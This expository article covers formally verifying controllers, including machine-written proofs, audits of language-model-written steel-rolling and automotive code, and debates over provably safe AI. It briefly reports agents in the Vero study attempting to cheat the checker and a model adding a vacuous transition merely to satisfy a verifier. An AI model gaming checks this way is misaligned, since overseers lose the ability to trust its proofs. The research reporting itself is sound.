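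The program that runs is often a translation of the one engineers analysed. *From Design to Implementation* (2013) describes a code generator that translates the proof along with the controller. It writes C code with a comment above the main loop stating that the stored values stay in a given ellipsoid, and further comments that trace this claim through each assignment. Frama-C, a tool that checks C programs against such comments, then tests the claim on the generated code, so users can rely on the property without trusting the generator.

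If no proof connects a program to its formal translation, engineers can compare their outputs. Ganguly and colleagues ran each Rust program and its Lean translation on the same inputs and kept only the pairs that agreed. Their theorems are about the Lean versions, so only tests support applying them to the Rust code. A proof about a controller must also account for its timing. If measurements can arrive a step late, the model must include the previous reading as an extra variable.

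### Proofs written by language models

Finding invariants and writing proofs used to require an expert, but language models became much better at both during 2025 and 2026. The longest-running measure of this progress is DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs in Dafny, a language with built-in contracts. The programs lack the hints, such as loop invariants, that the verifier needs. They average about 53 lines, according to *DafnyPro* (2026), so they are about as long as a short controller.

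*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that when the benchmark came out, the best model supplied working hints for 68% of the programs. By September 2025, the best single model succeeded on 89%, and 97% were solved by at least one model, according to *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). Models succeeded less often when they had to write both a program and its proof from a specification, with a success rate of 27% in Lean.

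Automated provers took longer to succeed on industrial code. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (2026) collected 600 verification conditions from industrial projects. In January 2026, the best specialised prover proved about 2% of them at the first attempt. In October, Ganguly and colleagues reported that their system, EasyProver, had settled 597 of the 600, proving 588 and showing that the other nine were false as stated.

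EasyProver runs Anthropic's Fable 5 as a group of agents that divide a proof among themselves, with more than 300 agents on the hardest proofs. Ganguly and colleagues did not test Fable 5 without this system, so the gain could come from the model, the organisation of the agents or the extra computing. Lean checked every proof, so readers can accept the proofs without trusting the model or the system around it.

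EasyProver did much worse on the programs translated from Rust. It proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements (52.7%) in up to 30 minutes each. It proved 84% of the statements about special cases and 31% of the explicit contracts. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since a language model wrote them. The programs solve programming puzzles and have loops and changing lists that many controllers do not have, but a controller's proof also has to account for the plant.

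Models also struggle when many proofs depend on one another. In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), agents had 90 minutes to write the code and proofs for each of 43 software projects. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. The unproved specifications in a project typically relied on a few shared invariants that the agent had not found. The checking system rejected 14% of the agent's remaining failures as attempts to cheat.

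In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications, and then proved all 250 of them. With the original algorithms, the agents had proved only 201. A model that writes a controller could likewise choose rules that are easy to prove, if the specification is strict enough to exclude useless ones.

A high acceptance rate can mean little if the programs make no claim about their output. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier method for generating Python code through Dafny. On one set of tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those contained no statement of what the output should be. For these, Dafny had proved basic properties, such as that the program finishes. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a guarantee that referred to a definition in the specification.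 Vempaty and colleagues criticize how people report such results rather than the method itself, whose prompt never asked for guarantees about the output. A verifier could similarly accept a controller after proving that it never divides by zero, without proving anything about where the machine part ends up.

Language models have also written proofs about closed loops. GPT-5, working with the proof assistant KeYmaera X, proved all five problems that Kabra and colleagues set, including the predator-prey problem. KeYmaera X's own automation had solved none of them, and one had taken a human expert three days. GPT-5 helped synthesise control rules for four of the five.

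Cao and colleagues tested their system on a larger set of 105 stability and safety problems, and it produced complete proofs for 81. Of those proofs, 22 needed Lean because solvers alone could not finish them. Only 25 of the 105 problems have five or more variables, so the results provide little evidence about machines such as walking robots. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) uses Z3 to prove key safety properties of 174 generated control programs for steel rolling and tests the remaining requirements.

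## What have audits of machine-written controllers found?

An automated audit proved that all 174 steel-rolling controllers written by a language model stay within three safety limits, usually taking a fraction of a second for each controller. The best of these controllers could still get stuck partway through a job, because no specification required it to finish. In two other projects, on truck and robot software, the proofs took seconds or minutes. But people first had to specify what the programs should do, which took an engineer about two weeks for each truck module.

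### The steel-rolling audit

In hot rolling, a heated steel slab passes between rollers several times and gets thinner each time. Before each pass, the controllers in *From Language Models to Control Policies* choose how many millimetres to thin the slab by, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The finished steel should have the right thickness, temperature and grain size (the size of its crystals).

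Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the controllers as Python functions, and a simulator scored each one on eight jobs. The best averaged 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a three-rule controller the researchers wrote by hand. But on a wider set of 81 jobs, the best controller exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, and the hand-written one did so 4 times. The score penalises passes that exceed these limits but does not forbid them, and none of the audit's 11 specifications limits force or torque.

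The researchers audited 18 controllers from the search run that produced the best one and 156 from a separate series of runs. Static checks first examine each program's text for problems such as forbidden commands or possible divisions by zero. Interval analysis, a form of abstract interpretation, then checks that the outputs stay within their limits. Next, the SMT solver Z3 tries to prove that the program meets its specifications. Finally, the audit runs the program on 207 inputs to test whatever Z3 could not handle. The researchers chose seven of these inputs as awkward cases, such as a slab only 0.1 mm thicker than its target, and the other 200 are random.

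The median audit took 0.05 seconds. At that speed, 174 audits take about nine seconds, compared with the 68 hours estimated earlier for one person to read 174 short programs. The table shows how many controllers Z3 proved correct on each specification and how many failed the tests.

| Specification | Proved by Z3 | Failed in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Never roll below the target thickness | 174 | 0 |
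| Never exceed the mill's limit for one pass | 174 | 0 |
| Never request a negative reduction | 174 | 0 |
| Remove more from a thicker slab | 0 | 13 |
| Wait longer when grains are smaller | 98 | 0 |
| Roll more slowly when force is higher | 45 | 0 |
| Vary the reduction with thickness | 0 | 0 |
| Vary the wait with temperature or grain size | 0 | 26 |
| Vary the speed with force or temperature | 0 | 92 |
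| Give the same output for the same input | 0 | 0 |
| Avoid sudden jumps after small input changes | 0 | 2 |

Z3 also found counterexamples for two controllers on the rule about force and speed. The audit counted all the failures as warnings because none involved a safety limit. Better-scoring programs tended to have slightly more warnings because they were longer and set off more of the static checks, so the number of warnings would not help anyone choose a controller.

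The three safety proofs establish less than the count of 174 suggests. Before each pass, the simulator gives the controller a list of permitted reductions in steps of 0.1 mm. The list excludes any reduction that would take the slab below its target or exceed the mill's limit. Z3 proved that every reduction on the list meets the three safety specifications, which follows almost directly from how the simulator builds the list. Only the tests checked whether a controller chooses from the list, and the simulator enforces the list anyway. On a real mill, the guarantee would therefore depend on software that builds and enforces the same list correctly.

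### A controller that stopped 3.4 mm short

The researchers then tried the controllers on 42 jobs outside the conditions used in the search, for example, with thicker slabs or thinner targets. The best controller failed to finish five, and the simple hand-written one failed to finish two.

In one of the five, the controller had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. It got as far as 5.400015 mm, so 3.400015 mm remained. The largest permitted reduction was 3.4 mm. The controller has a finishing rule for the last pass:

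if 0 < remaining thickness ≤ largest permitted reduction, remove everything that remains

The remaining thickness exceeded the permitted reduction by 0.000015 mm, or 15 nanometres, so the controller skipped this rule and went on to its general one:

reduction = thickness × (1 − e⁻ˢ)

The value of *s* is 0.8, 0.4 or 0.1, depending on the grain size. At 0.1, the formula gives 5.4 × 0.095, or about 0.5 mm. The simulator does not carry out reductions smaller than 1 mm, so the slab did not change. The controller kept receiving the same measurements and requesting the same 0.5 mm until the simulator's 25-pass limit ended the job.

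The same weakness affects other thicknesses. The permitted reductions come in steps of 0.1 mm and never exceed the thickness left to remove, so the finishing rule applies only when that amount is a whole number of tenths of a millimetre. In another example from the study, the target is 5 mm. At a thickness of 7.00 mm, the controller removes the remaining 2.0 mm, but at 7.05 mm it requests only 0.7 mm, which is again too small for the simulator to carry out.

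The second example lies within the conditions the audit covered, which included targets from 5 to 15 mm. The audit did not report the stall because none of its 11 specifications required progress. The researchers propose one that would have caught it:

if at least 1 mm remains and a 1 mm pass is permitted, the controller must request at least 1 mm

They expect that Z3 can check this property the same way as the safety limits. That may be optimistic, because the list of permitted reductions does not force a controller to choose a large one. Z3 would have to analyze each controller's own calculation of the reduction, and the audit tool could not translate that calculation for any of the 174 controllers. A controller could also satisfy the new property and still get stuck. If 0.6 mm is left to remove, every permitted pass is too small to carry out, so the controller cannot finish unless the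 mill accepts a slab 0.6 mm too thick.

The researchers' other remedy is to simulate each new job with four different controllers and use whichever does best. One such group of four finished 41 of the 42 unfamiliar jobs, and another finished all 42. Anyone who wanted to inspect the code before using it would then have to read four programs and trust the simulator used to choose between them.

### Dead code and the case against manual inspection

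The published excerpt from the best controller also contains a branch that never runs. A rule labelled "conservative" would split the remaining thickness into two passes if that thickness were smaller than the largest permitted reduction, but the finishing rule just before it has already acted in every such case. The dead branch does no harm by itself, but a reader who believes its label would think the controller had a gentler way to finish a slab. The audit's checks for problems with return statements, including dead paths, raised no warning about this controller.

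Like Guo and colleagues, the researchers value readable code because an expert can check each decision and adjust individual thresholds before use. But they write that manual inspection "does not scale", because a search produces dozens of candidates, each with effectively infinitely many inputs.

The number of candidates matters less if people read only the few controllers they plan to use, but the number of inputs is a problem even for one controller. To find the stall by reading, someone would have to combine the finishing rule with the 0.1 mm steps and the 1 mm minimum, which is a rule of the simulator and does not appear in the excerpt. The study did not have independent reviewers look for faults, so it doesn't measure how many would have found this one. After the stall showed up in simulation, the readable code let the researchers trace it to a single comparison.

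### Faults in the audit tool

Auditing all 174 controllers also exposed five defects in the audit tool, which the researchers fixed before producing the results above. Two were mistakes in the lists of permitted actions that the tool used for testing, and made 22 controllers appear to break rules they obeyed. Two others crashed parts of the tool.

The fifth defect was more dangerous because it produced false proofs. When the tool could not translate a new value for a variable into a formula, it kept the old one. In the best controller, the reduction starts at zero and a helper function then sets it. The tool could not translate the helper function, so Z3 analysed a controller that always requests zero. That controller never removes less from a thicker slab, so Z3 reported this property as proved for the best controller. The best controller actually requests a reduction of 2.0 mm for a 7.00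 mm slab and 0.7 mm for a 7.05 mm slab.

The tool issued invalid proofs of this specification for 63 controllers and invalid refutations for another 45. Some of the 63 may have met the specification, but the invalid proofs were not evidence that they did. After the repair, Z3 could not prove or refute the specification for any of the 174 controllers, so the check relied on the tests. The tests found violations in 13 controllers but missed the one in the best controller.

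The check on waiting times was also wrong. It compared a fixed formula with itself, so all 174 controllers passed regardless of what their code did. The corrected check proved that 98 of them met the specification.

People tend to notice false alarms because they look into why a controller failed, but they have no reason to look into a false proof. Here, the researchers knew what the controllers were supposed to do and had both the programs and the tool's code, yet they found the errors only when they ran the tool on many programs. They conclude that verification tools for generated code need tests of their own.

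### C code for trucks

Language models did much better on one of three vehicle software modules than on the other two. Sevenhuijsen, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification*, had ten models write the safety-critical modules in C, using four styles of prompt. For one module, 540 of the 800 generated programs passed formal verification of what they compute. For the other two, 59 and 46 did. These totals combine all the models and prompts, so the best model may have done much better. Some of the rejected programs may also be correct.

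People and an industrial static analyser checked whether these programs followed rules that the functional proof does not cover. The programs often complied. Typical violations were reading or writing a signal more than once, or making a variable available to more of the program than necessary. Reading a signal twice can matter in a vehicle because another part of the software may change it between reads, and the program would then use two different values for the same measurement.

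An earlier study at the truck maker Scania shows how much work comes before the proof. In *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software*, Patil, Ung and Nyberg (2024) derived the formal specifications by hand from written requirements of varying quality. They wrote 17 of them for a 400-line module that controls brake lights. One states that if the truck is in a normal state or a limited emergency state, and its supply voltage is not low, the brake lights must be enabled. A program that always enables the lights would also satisfy this specification on its own.

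Patil and colleagues knew their specifications might be incomplete, so they also compared the generated programs with Scania's own code, using a tool that looks for behavioral differences. The tool can fail to recognize that two programs are equivalent if their structures differ too much. They had also replaced the truck's shared signal database with ordinary variables inside the module. A proof about this simplified module can't reveal a problem with reading a signal twice, because nothing else can change the variable between the two readings.

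Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2026), in *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, report that specifying and verifying two Scania modules that software engineers had written took about two person-weeks per module. One module warns the driver when the power-steering fluid is low. Every 10 milliseconds, it reads a sensor and moves a timer up or down. The warning comes on when the timer reaches an upper limit and goes off when it returns to zero, so that a few stray readings don't make it flicker.

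The program for this module has 88 lines, and its specifications have 271. At 150 lines an hour, one person could read the program in about 35 minutes and the specifications in another 1 hour 48 minutes. Frama-C proved the required properties in about eight seconds, so most of the two weeks went into working out and writing down what the module should do.

Unclear written requirements were part of the difficulty. Amilon and colleagues resolved ambiguities by studying Scania's existing program, which would not be possible for a new controller. A specification based on existing code can also reproduce that code's mistakes.

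They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o to write the same modules and reported six representative programs. None of the three steering-fluid programs passed the functional proof within ten minutes. All three programs for the other module, which blocks a gearbox when the engine could overspeed, passed the proof. The two that Claude wrote also passed a check against MISRA C, a widely used set of coding rules, which Scania's own program had failed. Amilon and colleagues attribute that failure to Scania's adaptations of the rules, not to unsafe behavior.

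A program can also be proved functionally correct even though it calls functions it shouldn't, as long as those calls don't affect the outputs covered by the specification. Amilon and colleagues therefore wrote a separate contract for each module, listing which outside functions it may call, and built a tool to check it. All six generated programs passed. The tool does not yet check the order of the calls, which matters if one function has to prepare a signal before another reads it.

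### A safety controller for an underwater vehicle

The National Oceanography Centre developed the Last Response Engine, a safety controller for an autonomous underwater vehicle. It switches between four modes and can override the operator to avoid a collision, depending on how close the vehicle will come to an obstacle and how soon. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write a 613-line Java version of it from 51 written requirements. They also had the model write a 221-line controller for a ground robot and a 618-line one for a robot that searches for the source of a chemical leak.

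The FORGE pipeline requires the language model to write in a restricted form of Java. Software then extracts the controller's modes and the transitions between them, and three verifiers check the result. Dafny checks a contract for each transition, for example that the controller ends in the intended mode. FDR4 checks that the controller can't reach a mode in which it can't respond to any event, or get caught in an endless series of internal steps. The proof assistant Isabelle checks a stricter condition on the transitions, along with invariants on the stored values. When a check fails, FORGE turns the failure into an instruction for the language model, which revises the code.

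Wei and colleagues ran this process five times for each controller. All 15 runs passed every check after two or three versions of the code, while none of 30 programs written in a single attempt did. In a further 15 runs, the model received reports of compilation and translation problems but not the verifiers' results, and every final program failed at least one verifier. Eight of these programs failed only one, so FORGE would have accepted them without that verifier.

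A rejected controller would not necessarily have behaved dangerously. None of the ten single-attempt programs for the chemical detector compiled, and all ten for the ground robot used a name, "clock", that clashed with a reserved word in the verification tools. The underwater vehicle's results are better evidence, because nine of its ten programs compiled and Dafny rejected every one that reached it. But FORGE generates the contracts from the code, and some may be too strict. The most common error Dafny reported was that a transition might not lead to its intended mode because a higher-priority transition could take over, which may be exactly what a safety controller should do.

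The researchers considered one problem in the chemical detector harmless. Part of the detector's program has a final mode in which that part does nothing more. Dafny and FDR4 accepted this, but Isabelle required every mode to have a transition. The model added a transition from the final mode back to itself, which met Isabelle's requirement but did not make the robot safer.

FORGE also produced empty proofs at first, like those in *Verified but Vacuous*, because its original templates generated some conditions that were simply "true". Wei and colleagues strengthened the templates and added a check that rejects such conditions. They say that without the check, the first version of each program would have counted as an immediate success.

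People wrote the requirements, system descriptions and prompts. Wei and colleagues call this work a substantial effort but don't say how many hours it took. A person also started each run and reviewed its outcome. The tools took 1.6 to 14.6 minutes per run. Developers don't have to read the formal models.

The proofs cover only the controller's modes and transitions. FORGE can't handle models that combine these with continuous motion, so it can't prove that the underwater vehicle turns fast enough to avoid an obstacle. The results also depend on about 9,200 lines of translation scripts, 15 times the length of the vehicle's controller. Wei and colleagues have not proved that these scripts preserve the meaning of the Java code, and a mistake in one could have the same effect as the translation error in the steel-rolling audit. FORGE checks that each requirement has some corresponding code,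 but this check can't detect code that implements it incorrectly. Wei and colleagues therefore describe the results as evidence for a human safety engineer to review.

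## What can still go wrong after a proof?

A controller with a valid proof can still fail if unproved code passes it bad data, if the proof software, compiler or processor is faulty, if the plant behaves differently from its model, or if the specification leaves something out. There are documented cases of each, although some involved software without a formal proof.

### Unproved code around the proved part

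A controller depends on other software to read the sensors, start the controller on time and pass its commands to the motors. Proofs usually assume this software works.

The most detailed evidence about that assumption comes from servers. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each one, several computers hold copies of the same data, and a machine-checked proof covers the protocol, the rules that keep the copies consistent. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and tested the programs while duplicating and reordering network messages and making disk operations fail.

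Researchers found 16 faults in systems with proved code. Eleven were in the layer that connects the proved code to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. Nine of the 11 could crash or hang a server. Verdi, one of the systems, saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data. Verdi also relied on each network read returning a complete request, and it crashed when only part of a request had arrived. Code that reads messages from a sensor can have the same fault.

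One crash happened inside proved code. A Verdi function listed the entries that a slow server had missed, calling itself once for each entry. If the server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory. The proof covered the function's answer but not its memory use. Memory use can matter more on the small computers inside machines than on a server.

The proofs did exclude the faults they were meant to exclude. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol faults during a study that took more than eight months, and found none. In a sample of 555 faults that users and developers had reported in four unproved systems over one year, 12 were protocol faults, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the total numbers of faults because the unproved systems were larger and had far more users.

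IronFleet had the least unproved code. InfoQ (2015) listed the errors that IronFleet's proofs were said to rule out, including integer overflow and faults in rarely used recovery code. Fonseca and colleagues found four faults in IronFleet, but none made its server crash or return a wrong result.

Engineers can also use a proof to decide where to concentrate their tests. Tests aimed at the boundary of the proved part, the specifications and the tools could detect 13 of the 16 faults. The code at that boundary typically had only a few hundred lines. At Fagan's rate of 150 lines an hour, one person could read 300 lines in two hours.

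### Faulty proof tools, compilers and processors

Two of the faults in IronFleet's tools together made any program pass verification, even one that claimed a false statement was true. The download included a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed as soon as it started. The verifier then reported zero errors, followed by a message that the prover had crashed. The build program stopped reading at the zero, reported success and built the software.

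The tool in the steel-rolling audit also produced false proofs when it could not translate part of a program. Users can catch many such faults by giving the verifier a claim they know is false and checking that the verifier rejects it. Fonseca and colleagues recommend running this test on the computers that build the final software, because a verifier may work on one machine and crash on another. The faults they found were all outside the part of the verifier that does the reasoning. A proof that a separate program can check offers more protection, but users still have to make sure the check ran and read its result correctly.

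After source code has been proved correct, a compiler can still translate it into incorrect machine instructions. Fonseca and colleagues cite a study that tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 faults. Eleven of these were in CompCert, a C compiler with its own machine-checked proof.

Processors can also make errors. In 1994 users learned that Intel's Pentium gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions because a table built into the chip lacked five entries. The chip calculated 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. A proof that assumed correct division would not have revealed the error.

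A safety margin can absorb such small errors. With a bound of 1.9, the machine-part controller has a margin of 0.02, which is hundreds of times what a command error of this relative size would use up. A margin gives less protection against a worn-out circuit or a corrupted bit of memory, which can change a number by any amount. Engineers can prove properties of a chip's design, but an individual chip can still break.

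### Fetzer's objection and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer based a general objection on this difference in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are logical structures. But a running program, he said, is part of a chain of physical causes, whose effects people can learn only through experience, which never gives complete certainty. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

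In *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), a letter to the journal, ten researchers, including Victor Basili, whose reading experiments are described earlier, called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that their field had never promised absolute guarantees about hardware and that the article's argument would count equally against most of theoretical computer science.

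Fetzer replied that he had not called verification useless. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is not conclusive. He objected to people who pursued verification in the belief that it could guarantee performance. By then, the two sides disagreed more about what the field had claimed than about what a proof can do.

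In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) gives a much shorter refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. Verification compares a program with a specification, and if every program satisfies the specification, the proof takes a single step. Verification is therefore possible, but a proof of that kind gives nobody a reason to trust a machine.

In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise (1989) treats program verification as applied mathematics. Astronomers predict orbits by proving things about a model of the solar system, and the predictions are only as good as the model. Proofs that programs are correct have the same limit, and Barwise warns against confusing a model with the thing it represents.

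Much of the argument concerned a 1969 sentence by the computer scientist Tony Hoare, which said that people can in principle work out from a program's text every consequence of running it "in any given environment". In a later note, Barwise pointed out that "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. In his view, Fetzer is right if it means the surroundings, and Hoare is right if it means the model.

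Barwise thinks the models of computers used in proofs are better than most models in applied mathematics, because people built the machines and know how they work. He is much less confident about models of everything around the computer, and says that many faults in released software are situations its designers failed to anticipate. Fetzer's objection is therefore stronger for the plant than for the processor.

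Even when the model is uncertain, a proof narrows the search for the cause of a failure. Barwise quotes two other contributors to the debate, Dobson and Randell, who wrote that a proof shows "only that certain kinds of errors are not possible". If the error in the machine-part example goes above 2 despite the proof, then the error started above 2, the disturbance exceeded 0.1, the plant's numbers were wrong, the computer miscalculated the command, or the motor didn't deliver it. Engineers can check each possibility. Without a proof, they would also have to consider whether the control rule itself was wrong.

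### A plant that differs from its model

A small mistake in the plant model can invalidate a proof. In the machine-part model, an error grows by 20% a step if the controller sends no command. Suppose it really grows by 25%. If the disturbance stays at 0.1, an error of 1.9 becomes 1.975 after one step and about 2.07 after two, which is outside the range that the proof supposedly guaranteed. The controller keeps the error in range only if it starts at 1.6 or below.

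Engineers can protect against this by proving the claim for a range of plants. If they allow growth anywhere between 15% and 25%, the proof still works for a bound of 1.6, even if the growth changes from step to step. The guarantee covers a smaller range of errors but depends less on exact measurements. It still fails if wear or a heavier part pushes the growth above 25%.

Wider ranges don't help if the designers overlook a whole situation. In September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in rain and a strong wind. Its software blocked two braking aids, the wing spoilers and reverse thrust, until sensors indicated that the plane was on the ground. Reverse thrust required weight on both main landing gears, while the spoilers required either that or fast-spinning wheels. The plane touched down on one side first and its wheels slid on the water, so the braking aids came on about nine seconds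 late. The plane ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

Investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions, but the braking delay came from software that followed its rules, so a proof that it followed them would have succeeded. To prove that braking starts promptly after touchdown, engineers would also have had to model the landing gear and the wheels, and they would have missed the problem if their model left out sliding wheels and one-sided landings. Pilots and engineers who know how aircraft land are best placed to notice such an omission, whether or not they can read the program.

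### A robot that could stop trying

Specifications often require a controller to do something only if its surroundings meet certain conditions. A delivery robot, for example, cannot reach a table if every attempt to move fails, so its specification has to assume that some attempts succeed. This can create a loophole, because a robot that can make the assumption false can satisfy the specification without delivering anything.

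In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) found this loophole in software that generates robot supervisors. A supervisor is a high-level controller that chooses the robot's next action, such as moving or picking something up, and responds when the action succeeds or fails. The software takes a specification and either builds a supervisor that meets it or reports that none exists. In one test, a simulated robot had to take butter and bread from a kitchen to a dining table.

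One version of the specification assumed that, again and again, the robot would either complete a move or not be attempting one. This assumption was too weak because the robot had to spend a step recording each failed move, and it was not attempting a move during that step. The assumption therefore held even if every move failed, and the software correctly reported that no supervisor could guarantee delivery.

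Another version added a flag that switched on when the robot attempted a move and stayed on until a move succeeded. The new assumption was that, again and again, the flag would be off or a move would succeed. The software now found a supervisor, but the robot could stop trying after a failed move. The flag would then stay on and no further move could succeed, so the assumption would be false and the specification would no longer require delivery.

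In one of the resulting supervisors, the robot could get trapped in a loop, repeatedly trying to put an item down and never moving again. That supervisor contained 12 such traps. Conner and colleagues generated 44 supervisors from this version, varying how the specification encoded the actions and ordered its variables. All 44 contained at least one trap, even though they met their formal specification, including its safety requirements.

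In one setup, Conner and colleagues tried to fix this by requiring the robot to keep acting toward its goal while the flag was on. They got the same supervisor, because the new requirement also lapses when the assumption is false. The version they recommend makes no assumption about success and requires that the robot repeatedly either reach its goal or have an action fail. This led to usable supervisors in all six of their comparisons, but the guarantee is weaker because the robot is certain to reach its goal only if actions eventually stop failing.

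They also wrote an auditing program that searches each finished supervisor for states from which the robot can no longer reach its goal. The audit blocked all 44 faulty supervisors. Even with a supervisor that passes, the robot may never reach its goal, because it can circle forever through states from which the goal remains reachable.

A separate check searches the specification for the loophole before the software builds a supervisor. In the delivery task, it also flagged five specifications that led to sound supervisors. These warnings came from an assumption that the robot never carries two items at once, and they disappeared when Conner and colleagues reworded that assumption.

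Neither the synthesis nor the audit proves that the physical robot reports the outcome of each action correctly. Conner and colleagues tested this by flying a small quadcopter controlled by generated supervisors.

### Who checks the specification?

Conner and colleagues confirmed the problem by reading one of the early supervisors, which led them to automate the audit. The specification had seemed reasonable, and the fault was easier to recognise in what the robot would do.

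Checking a specification is another inspection task, but it can be much easier than checking code. An engineer who can't program can judge whether a machine part should stay within 2 mm of its target. That requirement applies to every controller that might run the machine, so people can read it once instead of 174 programs. It changes only when the task changes, while a search may rewrite the code hundreds of times.

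These advantages shrink when the specification is long or describes the program's internal workings. The specifications for Scania's steering-fluid module were three times as long as its code. A reader of the delivery robot's specification had to work out how a flag, a logging step and an unsuccessful move would interact over unlimited time. People find such reasoning hard, and participants in the capture-the-flag experiment judged sets of rules correctly only 45% of the time.

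Missing requirements are hard even for experts to see. IronFleet's server ignores repeated copies of a request, so a counter increases only once if the network delivers the same request twice. The specification did not require the server to do this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. They say the gap was not obvious at first. IronFleet's developers already knew about it and didn't consider it a fault, because they used a narrower definition of the consistency they had promised.

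Computers can help find such gaps. One method is to break a program on purpose and check whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that does this by disabling random pieces of code. Depending on the function they chose, the tool needed an average of 18 to about 8,000 attempts to remove the protection against repeated requests without failing verification. For the steel-rolling controllers, one attempt would have been enough. A controller that always requests a reduction of zero meets all three proved safety limits, so testing it would have shown that nothing required the job to finish.

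Engineers can also test a specification by proving what follows from it. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request could change the counter to any value. Anyone who expects a counter to go up by one can see that the specification is missing something. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that someone other than the specification's author should write such tests, because the author may overlook the same thing in both.

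When one language model writes both a program and its specification, it can make the same mistake in both, and a proof provides little protection against that. Fonseca and colleagues attribute much of the reliability of proved code to redundancy, since a fault gets through only if the code is wrong and the specification or verifier is wrong in a matching way. Suppose, for illustration, that two people independently write the code and the specification, and each has a 5% chance of misunderstanding a requirement. Both will misunderstand it in one case in 400, and even then their mistakes may not match. If a model misunderstands the requirement in 5% of cases and writes both texts from the same misunderstanding, the fault can pass in one case in 20.

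The redundancy is also lost if a model derives the specification from finished code. In *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, Camargo (2026) argues that an evaluation then depends on what it is supposed to evaluate. He recommends starting from what the people who rely on the system need. His essay presents no new data and concerns ordinary software, but the advice also applies to controllers. For the steel mill, people would write down that requirement before looking at any program: every slab must reach its target thickness. A model could still translate that sentence into a formula, and people could check the translation by asking for examples of jobs that satisfy the formula and jobs that break it.

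### The dispute over provably safe systems

Some researchers want proofs to be the main reason for trusting powerful AI and the systems it builds. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that people demand proof that such systems meet human-written requirements. AI would do the hard part, finding the proofs. A much simpler program could check them, so people would not have to trust the AI that produced them.

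Dalrymple and colleagues made a similar proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a certificate people can audit. For a controller, the world model includes the plant and its surroundings. The guarantees would be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of an accident, and would hold relative to the world model.

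Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major threats from AI. Proofs need complete rules, which Dickson argues physics, chemistry and biology are nowhere near having. Even with such rules, software would have difficulty getting accurate enough data about the actual situation. In a related objection, Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that somebody must then show that the proof's world model is accurate and the verification sound. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

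*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends that proposal against two critiques. Supporters have also appealed to Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that every statement that follows from a set of axioms has a proof. For a controller, the axioms include the plant model, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that model is accurate.

Both sides accept that a proof depends on its model of the system, but they disagree mainly about how good such models can be. Since 2024, language models have made proofs much easier to produce, as EasyProver's results on industrial code show. This weakens the objection that proofs take too much expert labour, but it does little to answer Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, whose doubts are about the model of the system.

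Those doubts are more serious for some plants than for others. Engineers can measure how a motor responds and add a margin for wear. A robot that works among people needs a model of how they move, including when they trip or behave unexpectedly. For an insulin pump, the plant is a patient's body, which responds differently after a meal or during exercise or illness.

The claim being proved also determines what engineers must model. They can prove from the program and its clock alone that the pump's program never requests more than a certain dose in an hour, whatever the glucose sensor reports. To prove that the patient's blood sugar stays at a safe level, they also need a model of the patient.

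## What do safety authorities accept as evidence?

Safety authorities accept a combination of written requirements, reviews, tests and sometimes proofs. None of the main standards for aircraft, industrial systems or cars accepts human review alone at its strictest level. Aviation rules don't forbid code written by a language model, but the developer has to check it as thoroughly as code written by a person.

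### One failure in a billion hours

A catastrophic failure in a large airliner is one that would probably kill most people on board. Regulators expect each possible failure of this kind to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take about 33 years to fly a billion hours.

Suppose a manufacturer wanted to show by testing alone that a controller meets this target. If the controller fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λ*t*). Setting this probability to 5%, as *ControlHarbor* does for its trials, gives the length of a perfect test that supports the claim with 95% confidence:

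*t* = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

If the failure rate λ is one per billion hours, the controller has to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take one unit about 340,000 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) used a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this target fails once in 10 billion hours on average, so testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running at once.

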